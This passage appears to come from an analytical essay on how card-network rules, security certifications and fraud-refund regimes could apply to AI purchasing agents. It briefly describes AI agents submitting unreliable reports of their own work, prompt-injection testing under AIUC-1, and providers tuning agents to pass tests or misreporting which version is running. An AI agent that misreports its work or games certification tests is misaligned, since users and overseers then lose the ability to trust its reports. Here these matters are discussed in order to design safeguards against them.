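The $160 pair would qualify if the authenticated intent included the $100 limit. Trail shoes would qualify if the user had asked for road shoes, but probably not if the user had only asked for "good running shoes". A flight with too short a connection would probably not qualify either. The protection therefore covers purchases that break the user's instructions much better than purchases where the agent filled gaps in those instructions badly. This restriction is sensible for a company that has to verify claims, and it gives users a reason to be specific.

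American Express can make this offer more easily than Visa because it issues many of its own cards as well as running the network. The terms do not specify whether American Express will recover its payments from the provider. If it does not recover them, the provider still has little financial reason to run the $0.05 check, although American Express could stop registering an agent that generates many claims.

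American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", and it is unclear whether it has started. Its first integration with an outside agent is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 and American Express extended to more cardholders in December (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). The wallet reduces the problem in another way, by having the user review the items and the total before each purchase and approve them with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*). This should catch many wrong purchases, but the record of that approval would also make it harder to blame the agent for a mistake the user overlooked.

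### Mistakes that chargebacks do not catch

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on chargebacks. It argues that existing dispute systems check for failures by the seller, such as undelivered goods or a wrong price, but an agent can order the wrong thing from an honest seller. In the paper's example, an agent books a hotel room for the wrong date, or with one king bed instead of two queens. The room exists, the price is right and the payment is valid, so the paper concludes that no chargeback applies and the user bears the loss.

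That conclusion is slightly too strong, since Goodwin expects some credit card users to dispute such purchases anyway and some merchants to lose those disputes. But this strengthens the objection in one respect, because the hotel then loses money for a mistake it could not have seen. Whether the user or the hotel pays, the provider that could fix the agent does not.

The pair propose RAILS, a protocol that checks an agent's work before payment becomes final. The user's request becomes a signed record of what the agent must deliver, including the dates and room type. After the agent acts, several verifiers compare that record with evidence such as the hotel's confirmation. The protocol then issues a decision that assigns fault, estimates the loss and directs the payment system to release or refund the money. RAILS ignores evidence below a set standard, so an agent's own claim that it did the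 job may not be enough.

The RAILS paper, written by employees of a company called Evolutionairy AI, tests the protocol on 180 synthetic cases. Nine language models read agents' reports of completed work and decided whether to approve payment. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, individual models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. RAILS approved none of it, because it rejected such reports as evidence. The four models that also approved none approved at most half of the legitimate work.

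These results show that an agent's own report is poor evidence, but they are less informative about shopping because the tests used invented reports of software fixes. A rule that rejects weak evidence will also delay honest work. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge a further gap. If the agent misunderstands the user and writes the wrong date into the signed record, every later check will approve the booking because it matches the record.

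A card network could adopt part of the idea without a new protocol. It could add a reason code for agent error and charge the loss to the provider whenever an order conflicts with the signed instructions. The shop would keep its money, and the dispute would count towards the provider's ratio instead of the shop's. For purchases that the instructions neither allowed nor ruled out, the network could split the loss between the provider and the user. The provider's share would need to be large enough to make useful checks worthwhile, at least 42% in the earlier example, and the user's share would encourage clearer instructions. Small providers might be unable to pay, so each would need a sponsoring bank or an insurer to cover what it couldn't, much as an acquirer does for a shop.

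## Security standards and private assessors

Card networks use both loss rules and required safeguards to protect card data, because one careless shop can expose the card numbers of millions of people. The networks also make businesses show that they have the safeguards, which form the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard has twelve main requirements. For example, a business must encrypt card numbers it sends over the internet, limit which staff can see them, log access to them and test its systems regularly.

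Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. The council also trains and approves assessors, but it does not penalize noncompliance. According to the PCI Security Standards Council (2012), each network decides who must comply and how to enforce the standard. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) puts Mastercard in charge of enforcement, but acquirers review their merchants' documents and report to Mastercard twice a year on the larger merchants. Mastercard does not accept the documents directly from merchants.

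### Who needs an outside assessor

Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* sorts merchants mainly by how many Mastercard transactions they handle in a year.

| Transactions a year | What the merchant completes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 million | A full assessment | An outside assessor or a certified employee |
| Over 1 million, up to 6 million | A self-assessment questionnaire | For some questionnaires, an outside assessor or a certified employee |
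| Over 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | A self-assessment questionnaire | The merchant |
| All others | A self-assessment questionnaire, though Mastercard requires no proof | The merchant |

Even the largest merchants can therefore use an employee certified by the council instead of an outside assessor. According to the programme page, an executive of the merchant may also sign the result, an option that is not in the 2024 FAQ. Mastercard is stricter with service providers. Payment processors, token service providers and some wallet operators must hire an outside assessor every year, whatever their size. An agent provider that handled users' card details might well belong to one of these classes.

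The business chooses and pays its own assessor, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose clients.

Some merchants can skip the yearly proof of compliance if they adopt safer technology, such as chip terminals or approved encryption. This seems better than inspection where it is available, because a shop that never holds readable card numbers cannot leak them. The same reasoning favours giving an AI agent a payment token limited to one shop, instead of certifying that it will protect a card number.

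### How many businesses comply

In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) report that only 32.4% of organisations complied fully in 2022, and they suspect weak enforcement. The figure comes from the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) by Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments. Verizon counted organisations that had every applicable control in place at an interim check, some months before their annual assessment. The result is less damning than it looks, because nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment, and on average only 3.2% of controls were missing. The 32.4% shows how many firms kept every control in place between audits. It is of little use for judging small shops that only assess themselves.

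The sample was also small. Verizon's totals are consistent with about 35 organisations in 2022 and 65 in 2023, so the 32.4% probably represents 11 firms. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 49%, and Verizon does not claim that its sample is representative.

The longer record is more convincing. Full compliance at the interim check peaked at 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020 and dropped to 14.3% in 2023. Verizon attributes part of the last drop to preparing for version 4.0 of the standard. It does not appear to have published figures for later years, so it is unclear how firms have done since March 2025, when they had to meet the new version in full.

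Park and Hastings compare PCI DSS with three public regimes: HIPAA, which protects health data in the United States; the GDPR, the EU's data protection law; and NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. They give these success rates of 92%, 87% and 70%, against 32% for PCI DSS. But they had no compliance rates for HIPAA or the GDPR, so they used a formula based on penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalty cases ÷ organisations)

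The 92% for HIPAA in 2022 comes from about 22 penalties among 2.5 to 3 million organisations. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100%. The multiplier is also arbitrary, and raising it to 100,000 would give the GDPR a success rate of about minus 34%. The figure for NIS2 is a projection of how many EU countries would write the directive into national law by the end of 2025, which doesn't show whether firms obey it. The ranking is therefore not evidence that public enforcement works better.

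The pair also put the maximum fine at $1.2 million a year under PCI DSS and 4% of a firm's global turnover under the GDPR. The comparison leaves out what networks charge after a breach, such as the $13.3 million that Visa took from Genesco's acquirers.

Park and Hastings's criticism of monitoring through banks, which may be lenient with merchants who pay them fees, does not depend on these numbers. They recommend an independent monitoring authority and public disclosure of who complies. They prefer disclosure to higher fines because higher fines might lead merchants to stop taking cards. Mastercard already publishes a monthly list of compliant service providers, so adding large merchants would be a small change. A similar public list would be useful for AI agents because users can't inspect them.

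### Breaches at firms that had passed

Heartland Payment Systems, a large American payment processor, passed a PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had broken into its network. They had taken data on more than 100 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers that March and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. The retailer Target obtained PCI DSS certification in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from its checkout systems that November and December.

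Visa usually replies that such firms had stopped complying by the time they were breached. Ellen Richey, then its chief enterprise risk officer, said in 2009 that investigators had not yet found a company that was compliant when it was breached.

There is some evidence that breached firms have weaker controls. Ciske van Oosten of Verizon told eWeek in 2018 that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had met the logging and monitoring requirement at the time of the breach. In Verizon's 2023 sample, 60.3% of organisations fully met that requirement at the interim check. The two groups come from different years and probably include different kinds of firm, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in controls.

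However, a finding that a breached firm had broken part of the standard is weak evidence. About two-thirds of the firms in Verizon's 2022 sample failed the full check, so an investigator who picked a firm at random would probably have found a violation too. Investigators also look harder after a breach, and they can disagree about what they find, as Visa's employee and the forensic firm did over Genesco.

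If every breach is taken as proof that compliance had lapsed, no breach can count against the standard or the assessor. The certificate then offers little assurance about the future. According to Verizon's 2015 report, as quoted in Digital Transactions, passing an assessment proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites, devices and systems that the assessor sampled. Breat, a Verizon assessor, says in the presentation *Beyond PCI* that compliance peaks at each assessment and declines in between, and calls the result an "illusion of security".

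A better rule would require the investigator to determine whether the control failed and, if so, when. If the control was already missing on the day of the assessment, the assessor made a mistake and should bear some of the loss. If the firm dropped the control later, the firm is responsible. If the control was working but the thieves got in anyway, the standard needs to change. Assessors would have to keep their evidence for this to work, and a certificate for AI agents would need the same provision from the start.

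### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The closest equivalent for agents is AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents need independent testers, just as car buyers rely on crash tests run by someone other than the manufacturer. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

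Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the provider's policies and safeguards and helps the provider close them. It then runs simulated attacks on the agent to check for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool use, harmful outputs and vulnerability to prompt injection. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited for these audits. BSI, a standards body, also audits providers' operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

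The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains.

| | PCI DSS for a large service provider | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the standard | A council that card networks founded | AIUC |
| Tester | An outside assessor | AIUC tests the agent, and an accredited auditor reviews the controls |
| Frequency | Full assessment yearly | Controls yearly, agent at least quarterly |
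| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The service provider | The agent provider |
| Who requires it | Card networks, by contract | Customers, if they choose to |

The last row shows the most important difference. A provider that fails AIUC-1 loses the certificate and the insurance linked to it, but can keep selling its agent to anyone who doesn't ask for either. A card network could change that by requiring the certificate from every agent provider it registers.

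The provider also has considerable control over what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the provider decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A company could certify a cautious customer service agent and let buyers assume that the certificate also covers its purchasing agent. Zeltser adds that providers can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

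### Insurance as a check on the tester

In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained an insurance policy for an AI agent. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) calls it the first such policy. It covers data leakage and financial losses from hallucinations, the false statements that AI models sometimes produce. According to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, ElevenLabs qualified for the policy through AIUC-1 certification, which involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations.

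Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that insurance will discipline providers faster than any governance framework because insurers price the risk of failure. This is plausible for losses that lead to claims, but not for harms that nobody reports.

Zeltser's main objection is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them an incentive to certify strictly, since AIUC would directly lose money on claims against certified agents.

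The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose that certifying a weak agent would earn AIUC $50,000 and add $400,000 to expected claims. AIUC would lose money only if it bore more than 12.5% of those claims. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policy, and Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* mentions Lloyd's of London, so other firms may bear most of the risk. Those insurers have a strong interest in honest tests, and could demand to see the results or commission their own tests. AIUC could also publish its share of the losses so that buyers could judge its incentive.

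### Agents that change every week

Card systems change slowly enough for annual assessments to make some sense, although Verizon's interim figures show how much can go wrong in a few months. An agent provider may switch models, connect another tool or rewrite the agent's instructions in any given week, and each of these changes can undo a safeguard that worked in testing.

If an agent changes every week, it goes through 52 versions in a year, and quarterly tests examine four of them. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of breaking a safeguard that the tests covered, and nobody repairs a broken safeguard before the next test. The chance that at least one safeguard has failed after *k* changes is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 23% after 13 weeks and 65% after a year. Quarterly testing therefore improves on an annual audit but still leaves a substantial risk.

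The tests are also limited even on the day they run. If an agent passes all 5,000 simulations, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 0.06%. Over 100,000 tasks a day, it could still fail up to 60 times, and an attacker will look for situations that the simulations missed. Sigman notes that an agent's behaviour can also vary with its context and other systems' responses, so it may change even when the provider has changed nothing.

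AIUC tries to keep up by revising the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, another of its auditors. By comparison, Verizon notes that PCI DSS has had 11 updates in about two decades. Frequent revision helps with new kinds of attack, but it does not show whether the current version of an agent still passes.

The certificate should name the version that passed, including its model, tools and prompts, and riskier changes should require more testing. Giving an agent the power to make payments would require a full test before release, while rewording a greeting might require only an automated rerun of the earlier simulations. Software can repeat thousands of simulations overnight, which no assessor could do with visits to a retailer's shops. Some of the tests would have to stay secret and change often, or providers would tune their agents to pass them.

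Leaving these tests to providers would be risky. In every year from 2014 to 2023, fewer organisations fully met the PCI DSS requirement to test security regularly than met any other PCI DSS requirement. A card network could enforce the tests by tying an agent's payment token to the last version that passed, so an untested release could not make payments. The network would still need a reliable way to tell which version was running, since a provider in a hurry could report the old one.

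## The networks' record on fraud and scams

Dispute ratios, fines and security standards exist to keep losses down, so the amount lost is a good test of how well they work. Over the past decade, card fraud has grown only slightly faster than card spending, a respectable result given that criminals keep changing their methods. But merchants and cardholders now bear most of the losses from US debit card fraud. The networks have also done much less about scams, in which a criminal deceives the victim into making the payment, than about card fraud.

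### Card fraud since 2014

Card fraud cost about $33 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Nilson Report figures that Mammoth Times (2026) republished. That was 6.43 cents per $100 of card spending, down from 6.58 cents in 2023. Nilson reported losses of $16.3 billion for 2014, or 5.65 cents per $100, and a rate of about 7.15 cents for 2016. Losses doubled in ten years, mostly because people spent more with cards. The rate rose about 14% over the decade but has fallen about 10% since 2016.

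The United States accounted for 26.31% of global card spending in 2024 and 41.87% of fraud losses, which works out to about 10.2 cents lost per $100 spent, compared with 5.1 cents elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard use largely the same rulebooks in both places, so the gap probably depends more on how each country adopted particular safeguards than on the rules. Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* forecast that the global fraud rate would fall again in 2025, but identified autonomous buying agents as a new factor.

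### Who pays for debit card fraud

Every two years the Federal Reserve surveys debit card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. The latest results are in *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025. The table shows each party's fraud losses per $10,000 of spending, calculated by multiplying its share of losses by the total.

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2021 | 2023 |
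|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 (38.3%) | $8.21 (46.9%) | $8.80 (49.9%) |
| Issuers | $4.66 (59.8%) | $5.85 (33.4%) | $4.99 (28.3%) |
| Cardholders | About $0.14 (under 1.8%) | $3.45 (19.7%) | $3.84 (21.8%) |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.50 | $17.63 |

The total loss per $10,000 more than doubled between 2011 and 2023, but issuers' losses rose by only 33 cents. Merchants and cardholders bore almost all of the increase.

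The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* blames the card networks for merchants' rising fraud costs. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the increase to online shopping, where merchants bear 65.1% of fraud losses. Merchants' share of online losses has fallen slightly since 2011, so the growth of online shopping could raise their costs without any change to the networks' rules. But the networks kept rules that left issuers with little of the growing loss.

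The coalition also argues that merchants pay for fraud in advance through debit card fees. US regulation lets large issuers charge a fixed fee plus 0.05% of each purchase, and the coalition says the 0.05% matches the average bank's fraud losses. That is $5 per $10,000, almost exactly what issuers lost in 2023. On these payments, merchants in effect cover much of the issuers' fraud losses as well as their own.

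The cardholders' share is surprising, since the networks advertise zero liability for fraud. Prepaid cards explain part of it, because their fraud rate is about 17 times that of ordinary Visa and Mastercard-type debit payments, and cardholders bear 56.3% of the losses from prepaid fraud. But the cardholders' share rose for every type of fraud in the survey. Some cardholders may have reported the fraud too late or failed to convince their bank, and others may never have noticed it.

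### What chip cards changed

The liability shift for chip cards took effect in Britain in 2005, ten years before it did for most US shops. The Federal Reserve's payments study found that US in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015, the year of the US shift, to $2.91 billion in 2016. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. That figure shows chips work where shops use them, but it excludes shops that had not upgraded, where thieves could still use copied cards.

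Data on debit cards are less encouraging. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, compared two kinds of debit network. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard traditionally relied on signatures, while networks such as Star and Pulse traditionally relied on PINs. Between 2015 and 2021, the counterfeit fraud rate fell only on the PIN-based networks. On the Visa and Mastercard type, it did not fall until 2021 to 2023, when it dropped by 0.9 basis points to 8.0. (A basis point is one cent per $100.)

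Petrol pumps may explain some of the delay. Card networks postponed the liability shift for pumps until April 2021 because replacing them was expensive, so thieves could keep using copied cards there for more than five years. Counterfeit fraud fell after that date, which is consistent with the liability shift having worked, though Hayashi's data do not separate pumps from shops.

Online fraud rose as in-person fraud fell. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, fraud on remote card payments grew from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because online debit purchases grew by 17.8% a year between 2009 and 2019. If remote fraud had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $4.0 billion. Thieves who could no longer use copied cards in shops may account for some of the remaining $0.6 billion. But the online fraud rate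 had been rising gradually since 2011, so the liability shift was at most one cause of its rise.

The liability shift was therefore probably the main reason US shops installed chip terminals, and much of the reason counterfeit fraud fell. It did little to reduce fraud with stolen cards, because a thief can use a real chip card unless it requires a PIN, and the main US liability shift rewarded shops for reading chips whether or not the cardholder entered one. Hayashi's 2023 rate for all in-person debit fraud was 14.2 basis points on networks of the Visa and Mastercard type and 5.1 on PIN-based networks. The rate for credit and debit cards together was 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. A liability shift for AI agents would likewise encourage the safeguard it named, but might leave an inexpensive complementary safeguard unused.

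### Zelle and payments made under deception

Unlike the victim of a stolen card, a scam victim makes the payment herself. If she sends $900 to someone posing as a landlord, the payment passes all her bank's security checks because she really is the customer, and US law generally does not require the bank to refund her. Card rules go further than the law by letting a buyer dispute a payment for goods that never existed. Instant bank transfers usually don't include a similar right to dispute.

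Zelle, launched in 2017, is the largest US network for such transfers between individuals. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. On 20 December 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued the operator and three of those banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo, Chase, Bank of America sued over alleged unchecked fraud* (2024), the CFPB alleged that the owners had rushed Zelle to market without proper safeguards, and that customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years.

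The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025, after the Trump administration had replaced the agency's leader and halted most of its work. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the agency cannot bring the same claims again (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services in state court that August, and her office linked the suit to the "change in the federal administration" (Fortune, 2025). The suit spent some months in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court in February 2026 (Law360, *The People of The State of New York v. Early Warning Services*, 2025).

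In July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond refused to dismiss most of the state's claims against Zelle. James alleges that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion, and that Zelle waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. By then the CFPB and members of Congress had begun investigating. Stempel reported for Reuters that Zelle conceded it still keeps the fees it earns on fraudulent payments. Zelle said it would appeal. The ruling allows the state to gather evidence, but the court has not decided whether Zelle broke the law.

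Zelle says that fraud and scams make up 0.02% of its transactions (Payment Expert, 2026). That is well below the 0.12% of payments that large issuers reported as fraudulent on Visa and Mastercard-type debit networks in 2023. The two rates are hard to compare because many Zelle payments go to friends and relatives, and victims who expect no refund have less reason to report a scam. Even if Zelle's rate is low, some of its users who are defrauded bear the whole loss, whereas victims of card fraud usually get their money back.

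Zelle also argues that scams begin long before any money moves, which is fair, since many start on social media or by phone. It adds that James's approach would offer criminals "guaranteed payouts". Britain has tested that prediction by making banks refund victims.

### Mandatory refunds in Britain

Britain calls these scams authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Before October 2024, it relied mainly on a voluntary code, which covered about 90% of the relevant transactions. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of customers' scam losses in 2023, while other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded only 17%. Private rules seem to have helped many victims, although the firms that signed may already have been more generous.

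Neither group generally paid when the stolen money arrived in an account it provided. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) changed that on 7 October 2024 by requiring the victim's bank and the recipient's bank to split eligible refunds equally. The victim's bank must normally refund the customer within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, cap the refund at £85,000, and refuse customers who failed to take enough care. The rule excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and ordinary disputes over the quality of goods.

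Frontier Economics, which the PSR commissioned to evaluate the policy, reported these results for its first year:

- Scam losses on Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system, were about 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year.
- Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.
- The share of scam losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.
- Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance.

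The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. But losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule. The firms with the most new liability were also the most likely to report major changes. One had its chief executive lead a review of its scam controls, then introduced machine learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half its forecast.

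By contrast, publishing each large bank's scam record had little direct effect on firms' behavior. This casts doubt on the idea that public disclosure could replace penalties in card security. A rulebook for AI agents that published providers' failure rates but did not make them pay for those failures might have equally little effect.

The banks' own figures look much worse. Seers reported for Reuters, in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, that APP losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. The figures differ largely because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens, whereas the banks' trade association, UK Finance, counts it when a bank closes the claim. A victim may take a year or more to realise that an investment was fake, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern scams from before the rule.

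That explanation is less convincing for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of the year were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier. Cases rose by 25%, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which buyers tend to discover quickly. The evaluation had already found a rise in the number of scam payments in spring and summer 2025. The available data are not enough to determine whether the rule produced a one-off improvement that criminals have since worked around, or whether losses would have risen even faster without it.

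Some criminals did adapt. Losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused most of that rise, its estimated net effect falls from a gain of £17–29 million a year to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. That range also includes £18 million credited to the rule for scams that victims had yet to report.

There is little sign that refunds made customers careless. In the rule's first 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to PSR (2026). This is only modest evidence against Zelle's prediction, because a survey found that just 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest could not have been relying on it.

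The PSR also reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. This figure is higher than Frontier Economics' 65% because it leaves out scams that the rule excludes. Frontier Economics found that firms' refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded scams differently. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026 in response to such inconsistencies.

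Banks object that the refund rule makes the wrong companies pay. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds help victims but do not stop the fraud. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases began on online platforms and 16% over telephone networks, but only payment firms had to refund victims. The objection is partly valid, since a platform can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it. But a bank can close the account that receives the money, and British banks did more about those accounts once they had to refund victims.

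### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules of 2026

Nacha's new rules require banks to look for scams but do not make them refund the victims. The first phase began on 20 March 2026 and covered every originating bank (ODFI), along with the largest originators, payment intermediaries and receiving banks (RDFIs). The rules extended to the rest in June. Every covered party must have risk-based procedures "reasonably intended" to identify suspicious payments and must review those procedures at least once a year. The duty on receiving banks is new and covers incoming credits, the payments that scammers collect.

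The rules cover unauthorised payments and payments authorised under "false pretenses". Nacha defines false pretenses as inducing a payment by misrepresenting who one is, whom one represents, or who owns the receiving account. A typical case is an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives a new account number. The definition excludes scams involving fake, non-existent or poor-quality goods, so it would not cover many of the purchase scams that dominate British cases.

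Suppose a company believes such an email and sends $80,000 to a thief's account. If the thief's bank notices that a week-old personal account has received a large business payment, it can delay access to the money and return it. If neither bank notices, the company normally bears the loss, as it did before. The rules do not require banks to check each payment before processing it, and they do not change how liability is divided between the banks.

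Nacha can fine a bank that has no monitoring procedures, but its average fine in 2025 was about $3,100. In Britain, a receiving bank owes £10,000 on a single eligible loss of £20,000. A bank deciding how many analysts to hire will probably give more weight to the British rule. The Nacha rules have been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge their effect on losses.

### Illegal merchants that kept their accounts

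Card networks forbid illegal sales and rely on acquirers to remove the merchants who make them. Acquirers can be very effective at this. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam email, including medicines and counterfeit watches, to trace the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the advertised goods in the study. A network that disciplined those three banks could have disrupted most of that trade.

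But an acquirer also earns fees from such merchants. In 2020 the processor First Data agreed to pay $40.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had ignored repeated warnings, including some from its own employees, about a sales agent who was opening accounts for scams. Those scams had affected hundreds of thousands of consumers. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina was a similar case in ACH. The US Justice Department alleged that the bank let a payment processor send about $2.4 billion in debits, some for fraudulent merchants and illegal lenders, even though some merchants had return rates above 30%. The bank earned more than $850,000 in fees and settled in 2014 for $1.2 million. A bank with even a modest chance of escaping detection could expect to profit on those terms.

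The best-known complaint against the networks concerns Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard suspended card payments on the site in December 2020, after a newspaper column described videos of child abuse there. Mastercard said its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content. Within days, Pornhub removed about 10 million videos from unverified users, which made up most of its library.

In 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman continue a lawsuit accusing Visa of knowingly helping the site's owner make money from a video of her as a child. The judge had not decided whether Visa was liable. Visa replied that the ruling mischaracterised its role, that it does not tolerate illegal use of its network and that it was the wrong defendant. The removals show how much influence the networks had over the site, and that they used it only after public pressure.

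Dispute ratios could hardly have revealed the abuse, because the site's customers received what they paid for and the people in the videos had made no payment to dispute.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Frontier Economics' figures help explain why private rules had not done more for scam victims. At the refund rates before October 2024, payment firms would have refunded about £39 million of the £73 million in losses that Britain now avoids each year, and customers would have borne the rest. Firms' additional costs were £44 million to £56 million, so the same effort would have lost them money even though it was worthwhile for the country. Some of those costs came from complying with the new rule, so voluntary prevention might have been cheaper. But the calculation fits the firms' behaviour, especially their weaker efforts against incoming fraud when they did not have to pay for it.

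Payment networks sometimes protect people who have no say in their rules. Card chargebacks cover buyers whose goods never arrive, the British code helped many scam victims, and in 2023 Zelle began requiring its banks to refund victims of some impostor scams. But the British code and Zelle's refunds came after regulators or legislators had begun pressing for action. On this evidence, private rules work best against losses that fall on the firms that write them, and they protect outsiders mainly when someone else makes outsiders' losses expensive for those firms.

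For AI agents, the outsiders would include a website owner whose server an agent overloads, or a person an agent deceives on its user's behalf. Neither has a contract with the agent provider, and the user may be satisfied. A rulebook could require the provider to compensate them directly, which would give the provider a reason to prevent the harm even if no customer complained. The requirement would need broad coverage, or harmful uses could move to whatever it excluded, as some British scams seem to have moved to international transfers.

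## Antitrust challenges to network rules

Some network rules determine which cards a shop must take, whether it may encourage customers to use a card that costs the shop less, and what its acquirer owes the issuer. These rules have little to do with fraud or honest dealing, and merchants and governments have challenged them under antitrust law since the 1990s. Antitrust law would also apply to rival AI companies that agreed to enforce a common rulebook.

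The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act. Section 1 forbids agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

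The networks' usual defence is that common rules make the product possible. A card is useful because shops will accept it even if they have never heard of the bank that issued it. Visa's financial institutions and merchant locations could form about 2.5 trillion pairs, far too many for separate contracts. That is a good reason to have a rulebook, but it doesn't justify every rule in it. Courts, regulators and settlements have removed several of the disputed rules, and the cards have usually kept working afterwards.

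### Honour-all-cards rules

Under an honour-all-cards rule, a shop that accepts any of a network's credit cards must accept all of them. The rule protects travellers with cards from small foreign banks and helps those banks compete with larger ones. It also stops the shop from refusing premium cards, whose higher interchange fees help pay for the cardholder's rewards.

Visa and Mastercard once applied the rule to debit cards as well, so shops that took their credit cards had to take their debit cards too. Merchants sued, arguing that the networks were using their power over credit cards to force this on them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York treated this as a tying claim. Tying is when a seller supplies one product only to buyers who also take another. The networks settled in 2003 and let shops accept either kind of card without the other. Nearly all US merchants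 that take debit cards still accept Visa's and Mastercard's, so the networks evidently did not need the wider rule to keep those cards useful.

Requiring shops to accept every issuer's cards is easier to defend. Without this rule, a large retailer could refuse the cards of any bank that would not cut its fee. That would push fees down, but customers could no longer rely on the logo on their card to know where it would be accepted.

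### Default interchange fees

When an issuer and an acquirer have no agreement of their own, the network's default interchange fee applies. Some default is necessary, because a shop that must accept every card could otherwise be charged whatever fee the issuer chose after the sale. But the default could be zero, with a ban on demanding a fee afterwards.

The European Commission ruled against Mastercard's cross-border interchange fees in 2007, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2014. The court held that a restriction is "ancillary", and so escapes the ban on anticompetitive agreements, only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable. Since December 2015, EU law has capped interchange fees on consumer cards at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit.

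The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Visa's and Mastercard's default fees restricted competition. In June 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal also ruled against their fees on commercial cards, and both networks said they would appeal.

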